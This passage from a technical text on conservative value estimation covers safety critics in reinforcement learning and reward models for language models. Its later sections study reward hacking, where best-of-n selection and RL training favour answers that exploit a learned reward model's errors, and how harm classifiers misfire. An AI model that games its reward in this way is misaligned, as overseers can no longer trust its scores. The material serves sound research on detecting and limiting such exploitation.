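Very low estimates cause a different problem when an agent goes on to learn by trial and error. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that agents trained with CQL often got worse at first, then spent many steps recovering what they had already learned.

Suppose the robot's learned route is worth 10, but CQL has pushed the route's estimated value down to 2. Online, the robot tries a detour worth 5. The new data raise the detour's estimate to 5, so the robot switches to the detour because it now looks better. It returns to the old route only after new experience has corrected that route's estimate too. In Nakamoto and colleagues' tests, performance recovered while the estimates rose to a realistic scale. Kim and Oh also saw a deeper drop with a larger w.

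Cal-QL changes one line of CQL. It stops lowering an estimate once it is below the value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] \;\text{ becomes }\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V_{\text{ref}}(s)\big)\big]$$

The program can calculate V_ref by adding up the rewards in the recorded episodes, without bootstrapping. If the data's policy earned 7 on average, the learned route's estimate stops near 7 instead of falling to 2, so the robot doesn't choose the detour at 5. Nakamoto and colleagues call such estimates calibrated.

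They tested the method on 11 maze and manipulation tasks. The table gives scores before and after online training.

| | CQL | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tasks | 42 → 71 | 44 → 90 |
| Turning a pen | 55 → 13 | 79 → 99 |
| Kitchen tasks, mixed data | 56 → 50 | 38 → 80 |
| Largest maze, diverse data | 25 → 87 | 33 → 95 |

Cal-QL had the best final score on nine tasks. Its average regret during online training, where 1 is the worst possible, was 0.22, compared with 0.41 for CQL. Calibration mattered most with narrow datasets. With diverse data, CQL's estimates were already at a realistic scale, and the two methods behaved similarly. Calibration does little for an agent that never trains online. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization* reports an offline AntMaze average of 49.9 for Cal-QL and 49.0 for CQL.

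Avoiding the initial drop could prevent accidents on a real robot, which would otherwise try inferior actions that it had already learned to reject. But the floor also stops the estimates of unfamiliar actions from falling below it. An action that would lose 20 points may still have an estimate near 7. This does no harm while the robot has a better option, but anyone who read the 7 as a cautious forecast would be badly misled.

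### What a lower bound on reward says about danger

Pessimism about reward keeps an agent close to what its data cover. If a careful operator produced the data, this also keeps the agent away from many dangers, including some that nobody thought to penalize. But that protection comes from the operator's habits, and the agent would learn a reckless operator's habits just as easily. Suppose a reckless operator used the passage on most trips, and the reward counts deliveries but ignores collisions. The passage then earns 12 points and the corridor 10. Because the data include many trips through the passage, CQL hardly lowers its estimated value, and the robot learns to use it. A lower bound of 11.5 on the passage's reward would be correct even though one trip in five would end in a collision.

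Kumar and colleagues also prove a "safe policy improvement" result for CQL. In this literature, "safe" means that the new policy very probably earns more reward than the old one, or only slightly less. If the old policy caused accidents that the reward did not account for, the new one may cause more of them and still meet the guarantee.

A lower bound is more informative when the reward includes the harm. If a trip through the passage can earn at most 12 points before the 20-point penalty for a collision, and its value is at least 7, collisions subtract at most 5 points on average. The probability of a collision is therefore at most 25 per cent (the true figure is 20). This reasoning requires an upper limit on the task reward and a lower bound on the value of that particular action. CQL with both terms does not provide the lower bound.

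The guarantee also covers only states in the data. Training never computes a value for an unrecorded state, but a deployed policy can reach one, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. A careful driver's records contain few skids, so a policy trained on them has little information about what to do once the car starts to slide.

For a separate cost critic, the designer has to reverse the sign of CQL's penalty, because pessimism about cost means estimating it high. For the same reason, the pessimistic choice between two cost estimates is the larger one.

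## Conservative estimates of failure probability and how they are checked

Reversing the sign of conservative Q-learning's penalty trains a safety critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues built an agent on this idea in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020). The agent learns online, and its only safety information is a yes-or-no signal of whether a catastrophic failure has occurred. A failure ends the episode.

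### Reversing the penalty

The critic is trained to minimize

$$w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

Q_C is the estimated probability of failure, D the stored experience, y the bootstrapped target and w the strength of the penalty. Training raises the estimates of actions that the current policy would take and lowers those of stored actions. For a table of values and a fixed target, the result is

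$$Q_C(a) = y(a) + w\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_D(a)} - 1\right)$$

where π_D(a) is the share of action a in the stored experience for that state. The policy's average estimate can't be too low if the targets are right, but a single action's estimate can.

Suppose the delivery robot fails on 2 per cent of trips down the corridor and 20 per cent of trips through the passage. Earlier, riskier policies used the passage on 80 per cent of the stored trips, and the current policy takes each route half the time. The estimates below use w = 0.1.

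| | True failure probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2% | 17.0% |
| Passage | 20% | 16.3% |
| Average for the policy | 11% | 16.6% |

The average is too high, as intended, but the passage now looks slightly safer than the corridor.

### Rejecting actions above a threshold

The agent uses the critic twice. A Lagrange multiplier puts a price on estimated risk when the policy is updated, and a filter checks each action before the agent takes it. An action passes if

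$$Q_C(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)(d - F)$$

where d is the permitted probability of failure per episode and F is the share of episodes that failed in the previous round. With γ = 0.99, d = 0.03 and F = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If F rises to 0.05, the threshold is negative and no true probability can meet it.

The program draws up to 100 candidate actions from the policy. If none passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated failure probability. This brings back the bias from choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates. For 100 equally risky actions with independent, normal errors, the lowest estimate is about 2.5 standard deviations too low on average. The penalty has to raise the estimates by more than that to keep the chosen action's estimate conservative.

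### The bound on failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of each new policy is at most

$$d + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

- d is the permitted failure probability.
- ζ is the error in the measured failure rate of the old policy, which shrinks as the agent completes more episodes.
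- Δ is the critic's average overestimate of how much the new policy's actions add to the risk. A more conservative critic lowers the bound.
- φ limits how far the policy may change in one update, and ϵ is the largest average effect of that change on the risk in any state.

In the experiments, φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, so the last term is about 1,400 times ϵ, as in the bound for MICE. In general, ϵ is only guaranteed to be at most 2, so the last term could be as large as 2,800. To cancel that, Δ would have to be about 28, but the program caps the critic's estimates at 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the failure probability with these settings.

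A designer also cannot strengthen the penalty indefinitely, because if the critic overestimated risk enough, the filter would reject every action and the agent would stop. The limit of 100 draws prevents this, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that it breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

### Results in five simulated tasks

The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments, which covered five tasks. Two involved crossing a maze with traps, one with a simple point-like agent and the other with a car. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, in one case without toppling it and in the other without letting it leave a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. Each method had four training runs.

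The agent with the conservative critic had up to 50 per cent fewer failures during training than earlier safe-exploration methods, and earned similar or higher reward. CPO and an agent with an ensemble of 20 ordinary safety critics also eventually came close to zero failures, but took much longer.

A stricter limit led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with a limit of zero, the agents failed quite a few times. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to the critic's errors early in training, and report that failure rates fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Some failures are unavoidable because the critic needs examples of failure to learn from. In the car task, failures fell when every method was given 1,000 labelled steps before training, and the conservative critic benefited most.

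### How uniform caution stalls learning

An actor learns to reduce risk by following the slope of the critic's estimate, which is how much the estimate changes when the action changes slightly. Adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change the slope, but capping the estimates can flatten it. Suppose the true failure probabilities at low, medium and high speed are 5, 30 and 90 per cent. If the critic adds 70 points to each and caps the results at 100, the estimates become 75, 100 and 100. An agent at high speed then has no reason to slow to medium speed.

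Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, found a related problem in a navigation task with 20 hazards. The conservative critic predicted high costs almost everywhere and blurred the edges of the hazards. The mean squared error between the slopes of its cost map and the true slopes was 1.95, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic. The conservative critic separated hazardous areas from safe ones slightly better on average, but it gave the actor less guidance on how to get from hazardous areas to safe ones.

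Inflated estimates of failure probability also give the cost term more weight in states that are already safe, where the agent could otherwise focus on increasing its reward.

### Concentrating caution where the critic is unsure

Bethell and colleagues' own method, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), varies the penalty from one stored action to the next. It first calculates a score u for how strongly the critic's parameters depend on that example. In the simplest case, where n examples in a batch affect the critic in exactly the same way and no others resemble them, each has a score of about 1/n. The score therefore behaves much like the inverse of a visit count.

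The penalty's weight is log(1 + u), doubled if the action's estimated cost is above the batch average. An unfamiliar, costly action with a score of 1 has a weight of 1.39, while a familiar, cheap one with a score of 0.05 has a weight of 0.05. (The paper's text describes a penalty that raises the estimated cost of alternative actions, but the printed formula would lower it, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign.)

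A second step, refinement, is meant to reduce the uncertainty itself. For the most uncertain examples, the program finds nearby examples where the critic's predictions are confident, averages their costs with more weight on the nearest, and moves the uncertain estimate towards that average. If one neighbour at distance 1 has a cost of 0 and another at distance 3 has a cost of 1, the target is 0.25. The averaging assumes that cost changes smoothly, so a small hazard surrounded by safe examples could disappear from the estimates. Another problem is that the formula, as written, averages immediate costs, although the critic is supposed to estimate all future cost.

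On the map of 20 hazards, USC reduced the slope error to 0.10, 83 per cent below the ordinary critic's. The paper also reports about 40 per cent fewer safety violations. That figure matches the results on two button-pressing tasks, but the baseline there is an agent with no safety mechanism. Its average cost during training was 9.5 on one task and 10.3 on the other, compared with 6.0 and 6.3 for USC. USC had a lower training cost than the conservative critic on five of six tasks, mostly by small margins.

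The next table gives results from ten test runs after training. Every method used the same basic learning algorithm, so the conservative critic here differs from Bharadhwaj and colleagues' original system.

| Task | Cost budget | Conservative critic: reward | Conservative critic: cost | USC: reward | USC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 9 hazards | 1 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Navigation, 20 hazards | 5 | 9.4 | 27.0 | 9.5 | 20.3 |
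| Buttons, 8 hazards | 5 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 15.9 |
| Buttons, 14 hazards | 5 | 6.3 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 13.6 |
| Robot arm reaching | 5 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Running with a speed limit | 0.1 | 8.7 | 16.0 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

On the two button tasks, USC pressed the right button in every run, while the conservative agent succeeded in 70 and 80 per cent of runs. But USC exceeded the cost budget on four of the six tasks, and on the easier button task its cost was twice the conservative agent's. Costs varied so much between runs that most of these differences are uncertain. The evidence that USC produces sharper cost estimates is stronger than the evidence that it makes agents safer.

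### Upper bounds on cost from fixed data

Designers of offline agents often rely on an upper bound on cost. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses the same kind of bound as CAL, an ensemble's mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation. This bound has the same weakness as CAL's, because critics trained on data without collisions may all give similar estimates that are far too low.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, also train a pessimistic cost critic, and in addition they keep the agent close to the policy that produced the data. They first train a generative model to imitate the recorded actions, then penalize the agent's policy for departing from it. They prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

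$$J_c(\pi_D) + \frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma\,\epsilon_b)\sqrt{2\kappa}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where J_c(π_D) is the expected cost of the data's policy, c_max is the highest cost of a single step and κ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. The term ϵ_b measures how much a single action by the data's policy would change the new policy's expected cost.

The bound is very loose at the usual discount factor. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. Even if ϵ_b is zero, the added term is below 100 only when κ is below 0.00005, roughly the difference between choosing a route 50 per cent and 50.5 per cent of the time. The bound also starts from the cost of the policy that collected the data, so it offers little reassurance if that policy was reckless.

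### Testing a risk estimate

The most direct test of a single estimate is to compare it with the failure rate in repeated runs from the same state and action. This takes many runs when failures are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an action fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

Testers can also check whether a critic is calibrated, meaning that 10 per cent of the actions it rates at 10 per cent lead to failure, and likewise for every other figure. They run the policy, record each estimate and whether a failure followed, group the records by estimate and compare each group's failure rate with the estimate. Steps from one episode mostly share the same outcome, so 1,000 steps from two episodes provide little more evidence than two observations.

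At γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen in 100 steps has a discounted value of 0.37, so a perfectly trained critic would appear to underestimate its probability unless the tester discounts the observed failures in the same way. A deliberately conservative critic should overestimate risk, so fewer than 10 per cent of the cases it gives a 10 per cent chance of failure should end in failure.

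Calibration alone doesn't make a critic useful. If one action in ten leads to failure, a critic that estimates 10 per cent for every action is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help the agent choose safer actions.

Bethell and colleagues call USC's uncertainty scores well calibrated because prediction errors rise almost steadily as the scores rise. This shows that the scores indicate which estimates to distrust, but not that the predicted costs match the observed ones.

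When an agent uses a critic to filter actions, the most relevant figure is the false-safe rate, the share of unsafe actions that the critic labels safe. A critic can overestimate risk on average and still have a high false-safe rate.

| Kind of action | Number | True failure probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 1% | 10% |
| Familiar hazard | 80 | 50% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar hazard | 20 | 50% | 3% |

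The critic's average estimate of failure probability is 14.7 per cent and the true average is 5.9 per cent, so the critic looks very cautious. With a threshold of 15 per cent, 920 actions pass, including 20 of the 100 hazardous ones, a false-safe rate of 20 per cent. Those 20 account for 10 of the 19 failures expected among the actions that pass.

Tightening the threshold to 5 per cent makes matters worse, because the filter then blocks all the ordinary actions and passes only the unfamiliar hazards. A tester could discover the problem by grouping actions by their estimated failure probability, since half of those rated at 3 per cent end in failure, but only if the sample includes enough of them.

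### A hazard critic that passes unsafe actions

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, measured false-safe rates for their method, FOCAL. Its hazard critic estimates the worst future violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. A step without a violation counts as −1 and a step with one counts as 25, and an action passes if its estimate is zero or below. FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions, discards those that don't pass and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest hazard estimate.

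The design is cautious because it uses the higher of two hazard estimates, and FOCAL kept its average cost within the limit on all 26 benchmark tasks. But the critic misclassified many steps. In the table, a step is unsafe if a violation occurs at that step or later in the episode.

| Task | Unsafe steps passed as safe | Safe steps flagged as unsafe | Passed steps that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
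| Drone, running | 25.7% | 32.4% | 94.4% |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 22.1% | 31.2% | 89.7% |
| Car, circling | 12.5% | 21.9% | 97.0% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | No unsafe steps | 20.3% | 100% |
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | No unsafe steps | 9.2% | 100% |

The drone's critic looks reliable in the last column only because most steps were safe. The percentages imply that about 540 of the drone's 4,000 steps were unsafe, and that the critic failed to flag about 140 of those. The critic was also overcautious on safe steps. FOCAL takes a flagged action only when every candidate is flagged, so the critic must have flagged all 16 candidates in nearly a third of the drone's safe steps.

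Some of the missed violations may not be due to errors in the critic. Its estimate assumes the safest possible behaviour afterwards, but the agent went on to pursue reward. Keswani and colleagues note that the errors also reflect the policy's later actions. Restarting from the same states and following the safest available policy would separate the critic's errors from the effect of those actions. FOCAL also selects high-reward actions from those that pass, which favours dangerous actions with low hazard estimates.

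The values −1 and 25 also set a tolerance. If an action leads to a violation on the next step with probability p and is otherwise completely safe, its average hazard is below zero when p is under about 4 per cent, so a perfectly trained critic would pass it.

### Certifying the training data

Another approach is to use labelled examples to certify the data that an agent learns from. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, do this for cases where nobody can write down a cost function, but people can say which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole episode exceeded its cost budget. The method has four steps:

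1. Train a network on the comparisons to give each state a safety score.
2. Average the scores over each recorded episode.
3. Use 200 randomly chosen episodes, labelled as within or over budget, to set a threshold on that average.
4. Train a policy to imitate the episodes above the threshold.

The third step starts with a strict threshold that keeps the top 15 per cent of episodes. In a large dataset, about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes will be above it. If a quarter of all the episodes above the threshold were unsafe, a sample of 30 would contain four or fewer unsafe ones less than 10 per cent of the time. The procedure therefore accepts the threshold if the sample contains at most four unsafe episodes, and then tests a looser one. It stops at the first threshold that fails the test and returns the last one that passed. If the strictest threshold fails, it certifies nothing.

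The procedure is guaranteed to have at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the episodes are unsafe. This guarantee holds however poor the safety scores are, because bad scores only make refusal more likely. It requires correct labels, a uniformly random sample from the same dataset, and scores and candidate thresholds fixed before the sample was drawn.

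Haroon and Fleming tested the guarantee by redrawing the labelled sample 2,000 times for each task, training run and sample size. The rate of false certification never exceeded 7.8 per cent. But the guarantee covers all draws, including those that end in refusal, so it can be a poor guide to whether an issued certificate is correct. On one task, the procedure certified a selection in fewer than 1 per cent of draws, and every one of those certificates was wrong. If the procedure certifies in half of draws, the guarantee still allows up to a fifth of its certificates to be wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting an estimate of the certification rate with each certificate.

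The procedure certified selections on only four of 15 benchmark tasks and fell back on a small, uncertified selection on the others. The resulting policies met their average cost budgets on 12 tasks. Policies that imitated all the truly safe episodes also met their budgets on 12, but identifying those episodes requires a label for every episode. All the labels and comparisons came from the benchmark's own cost function, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with human judges.

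Safe training data does not guarantee a safe policy. On a swimming task, only 14.5 per cent of the selected episodes were unsafe, although the procedure had not certified the selection. The policy trained on them had an average cost of 59, against a budget of 20. Even a policy that imitated only safe episodes averaged 37. An imitator makes small mistakes, which can take it over budget if the recorded episodes were already close to the limit. The labels also don't distinguish an episode that is 1 point over budget from one that is 200 over.

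Haroon and Fleming had to run the finished policies to learn how risky they were. They used the results to calculate a statistical bound, pooled over all 15 tasks, on the probability that an episode exceeds its budget. The bound was 22.4 per cent for their method and 62.7 per cent for imitation of the whole dataset. For ten tasks, they could confirm that the average cost was within budget on every training run.

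## Language models: choosing answers by a learned score

A language model can write many answers to the same question, and developers often use a second, learned model to score them and pick the best. An answer can get the highest score because it is good or because the second model overrated it, so that score tends to be too high.

### Reward models and best-of-n selection

A reward model is a network that reads a question and an answer and outputs a score. Developers usually train it on comparisons, in which people see two answers and choose the one they prefer. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

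$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, people prefer A 73 per cent of the time, and a 3-point lead raises this to 95 per cent. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well.

In best-of-n selection, the language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This repeats the maximization bias of Q-learning. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that shows its size. If true quality varies between answers with standard deviation s, and the scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation e, the real share of the winner's advantage over the average answer is

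$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

When the errors vary as much as true quality does, the share is one half. The table gives the winner's average lead with 16 answers and s = 1.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Apparent lead | Real lead | Illusory part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

A perfect judge would pick an answer 1.77 above average, so errors as large as the differences in quality also make the answer the user gets about 0.5 worse.

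Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it did better on a small test. The final version's test score exceeded its accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

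More test questions reduce that kind of noise, but scoring the same answer again with the same reward model returns the same number. The model's errors come from its training. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and they gave widely different scores to one short answer about who created Superman.

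In the formula above, generating more answers always helps, because the real lead grows along with the illusory one. Actual reward models can do worse. If one answer in 100 exploits a flaw that earns it the top score, a batch of 16 has a 15 per cent chance of containing such an answer and a batch of 512 has a 99 per cent chance, so past some point a longer search mostly selects answers that exploit the flaw.

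A model can have this problem even when its average accuracy is high. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts past outcomes as accurately as one likes, yet recommends an option that achieves nothing. The past data rarely included options like that one, so the model's large error on it barely affected its average accuracy.

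### When the score is a judgment of harmlessness

If the score measures harmlessness, best-of-n selection makes the chosen answer look safer than it is. If a developer releases only answers that score at least 2 points above average, the best of 16 answers passes 73 per cent of the time in the table row with equal variation. But an answer with a typical winning score of 2.5 has only about a 14 per cent chance of truly being at least 2 points safer than average.

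Some developers train separate models to score helpfulness and harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes this approach, called Safe RLHF, which maximizes the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a limit. The paper adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model very probably meets the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the language model unchanged and trades off the two scores as the model writes.

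Harm scores can also be too high for harmless answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) found that a learned harm model heavily penalized harmless answers containing words such as "lock picking" or "dangerous". This happens partly because training on comparisons forces the model to rate one of two harmless answers as more harmful. Developers can add labels that say whether each answer is harmful in itself, but nine answers yield 36 comparisons and only nine labels, so the comparisons dominate training. A model that reacts to keywords can also give a low harm score to harmful advice that avoids those words, and selecting for low scores would then favour that advice.

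### What a KL penalty does and does not correct

Developers also use the score to retrain the language model itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that they usually add a penalty for departing from a reference model, often the version from just before this stage of training, because a model that maximized the score alone might exploit its errors. The objective for each question is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

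where y is an answer, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution follows from the same algebra as the softmax policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

The retrained model thus multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. For example, the reference model might give a bad answer once in 1,000 attempts, and that answer's score might mistakenly be 5 points higher than every other answer's.

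| β | How often the retrained model gives the bad answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 96% |

A stronger penalty reduces the damage, but at any strength the bad answer becomes more common than it was before training. An excellent answer that deserved its extra 5 points would become more common by the same amount. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not in which direction, because the penalty doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

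In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) cite a controlled 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. As training moved a model further from its starting point, the score it was trained on kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose at first and then fell. A KL penalty can stop training near the peak of the second score, if the developer knows where that peak is.

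Even a small KL divergence allows large exploitation if a few answers have extreme scores. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer with a false score of 10,000 once in 100 million attempts. A policy that gives it once in 1,000 attempts gains 10 points on average, at a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.01. If the false score is a million and the reference gives the answer once in a trillion attempts, the same policy frequency gains 1,000 points at a divergence of about 0.02. This failure is known as catastrophic Goodhart. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on the Rényi divergence keeps the score inflation bounded for a broad class of score distributions.

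The KL penalty is related to the entropy bonus, but it has a different effect on language. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathcal{H}(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

The first term rewards randomness, and the second rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. Choosing each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has an entropy of 11.5, so an entropy bonus would add 11.5β per token to the reward for gibberish. If the reference model's log probability for such tokens averages −20, the KL penalty subtracts 8.5β per token instead.

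The KL penalty and an entropy bonus both change the objective that a critic learns to predict, and they shift its estimates in opposite directions. Many programs subtract the KL penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the end, so a critic trained on the total predicts the score minus the penalties still to come. Because expected KL penalties are never negative, an accurate critic's estimate is never higher than the expected score alone. An entropy bonus over tokens would raise the estimate.

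*Scaling Up RL* (2025) compared several ways to keep a language model's answers diverse while training it to reason. It describes a fixed entropy bonus as notoriously hard to tune. Its final design includes a KL penalty, which also kept the model from drifting too far from the reference model.

### Turning curiosity into caution

A more direct correction lowers the scores that are least trustworthy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by reversing RND, the novelty bonus based on how badly one network predicts another's output. Their method works as follows:

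1. Collect ordinary answers from the language model to a set of training questions.
2. Train a small network to predict what an inner layer of the reward model computes for each answer.
3. For every new answer, measure the prediction error.
4. Subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score, and choose the answer with the highest result.

They tested this on a language model with 3 billion parameters, using up to 512 answers per question. The second network learned only from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows the best accuracy at any number of answers, and then the accuracy at 512.

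| Chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best.

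Two examples suggest that the improvement may have come partly from the penalty enforcing the required format. Out of 1,000 answers to one question, the answer the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another question, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. The penalty does not protect against a common mistake written in a familiar style.

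When Yu and colleagues used a target network with random weights, as RND does, the best accuracy at 512 answers was 74.9 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent when they used the reward model's inner layer as the target. Larger predictors did slightly worse than small ones, even though they predicted the target more accurately, because they also predicted it well for unusual answers. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work on safety tasks too, but they tested it only on reasoning.

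### How much to subtract for uncertainty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from a distribution over possible scores. The optimistic version is the exponential average from control as inference, and reversing the sign of the exponent gives the pessimistic one:

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] \;\approx\; \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

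Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the possible scores, and the approximation is exact if the scores are normally distributed. Using the same β as in the KL penalty leaves no extra setting to tune, although Hahami and colleagues say the two β values could differ.

The formula connects three rules that developers already use with ensembles of reward models. It approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. In between, it resembles the average minus a multiple of the variance. For example, if eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −3, the formula's result falls from near the average of 1 toward −3 as β shrinks.

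| β | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score | Average minus σ²/2β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.8 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | −2.6 | −7.0 |

At β = 0.25, the approximation is far below all ten models' scores, so it is a poor guide when scores split this way. Small ensembles also make the variance estimate unreliable, with a typical error of about 71 per cent for five models. The paper contains no experiments on language models, and its penalty helps only if the spread of scores tracks their error.

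Banerjee and colleagues use variance differently, strengthening the penalty for departing from the reference model on answers whose scores are uncertain. In a small simulation with three options, a policy that ignored variance had a 39 per cent chance of ending up worse than the starting policy. Taking variance into account cut this to 0.15 per cent. They acknowledge that the cautious policy can earn less reward when the estimates are accurate.

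Assuming the worst can hurt performance too much. Wang and colleagues trained one model to maximize its reward under the least favourable plausible scores. Its best result, as judged by a separate reward model, was 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO. They then minimized worst-case *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same plausible scores, and that version reached 1.43. Worst-case reward can discourage a choice just because every option might turn out badly, whereas regret still reflects which option looks better.

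### Errors that every judge shares

An ensemble can correct only the errors on which its members differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out for J judges whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, four judges reduce the variance to 0.625σ², as 1.6 independent judges would, and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5σ². In one test with real reward models, four judges reduced the variance about as much as 1.5 independent ones would.

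If every judge overrates long answers by 3 points, those answers' average and lowest scores are both 3 points too high. The variance doesn't change, so subtracting a multiple of it doesn't remove the error. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to detect such a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Detecting it requires another check, such as verified solutions or human review. Afrin and Shihab also show that choosing among K answers can inflate the winner's score by an amount that grows no faster than √(log K), provided the errors have no heavy tails.

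One study tested six ways of combining five judges' scores on 120 mathematics questions, choosing among 32 answers from a very small language model. The plain average picked a correct answer 10 per cent of the time. The alternatives, which included taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement, ranged from 7.5 to 10.8 per cent, and none differed reliably from the average. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer 37 per cent of the time. With so few correct answers to find, the test could easily have missed modest differences between the methods. Using five judges instead of one made the winning answer's score less overstated and raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points.

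Training the members of an ensemble on separate data makes their errors less alike. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) divides the human comparisons among several copies of a language model and trains each copy directly on its share, without a reward model. The combined system favours answers to which every copy gives a reasonably high probability. It outperformed standard Direct Preference Optimization on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. But a bias common to the people who made the comparisons would appear in every copy's data.

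### Critics that judge unfinished answers

A reward model usually scores a finished answer, while a critic estimates the expected reward from an answer in progress. In PPO training on mathematics problems, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the critic estimates the probability that the answer will be correct. The difference between the reward and this estimate is called the advantage, and training makes the choices that led to an answer more likely when it is positive and less likely when it is negative.

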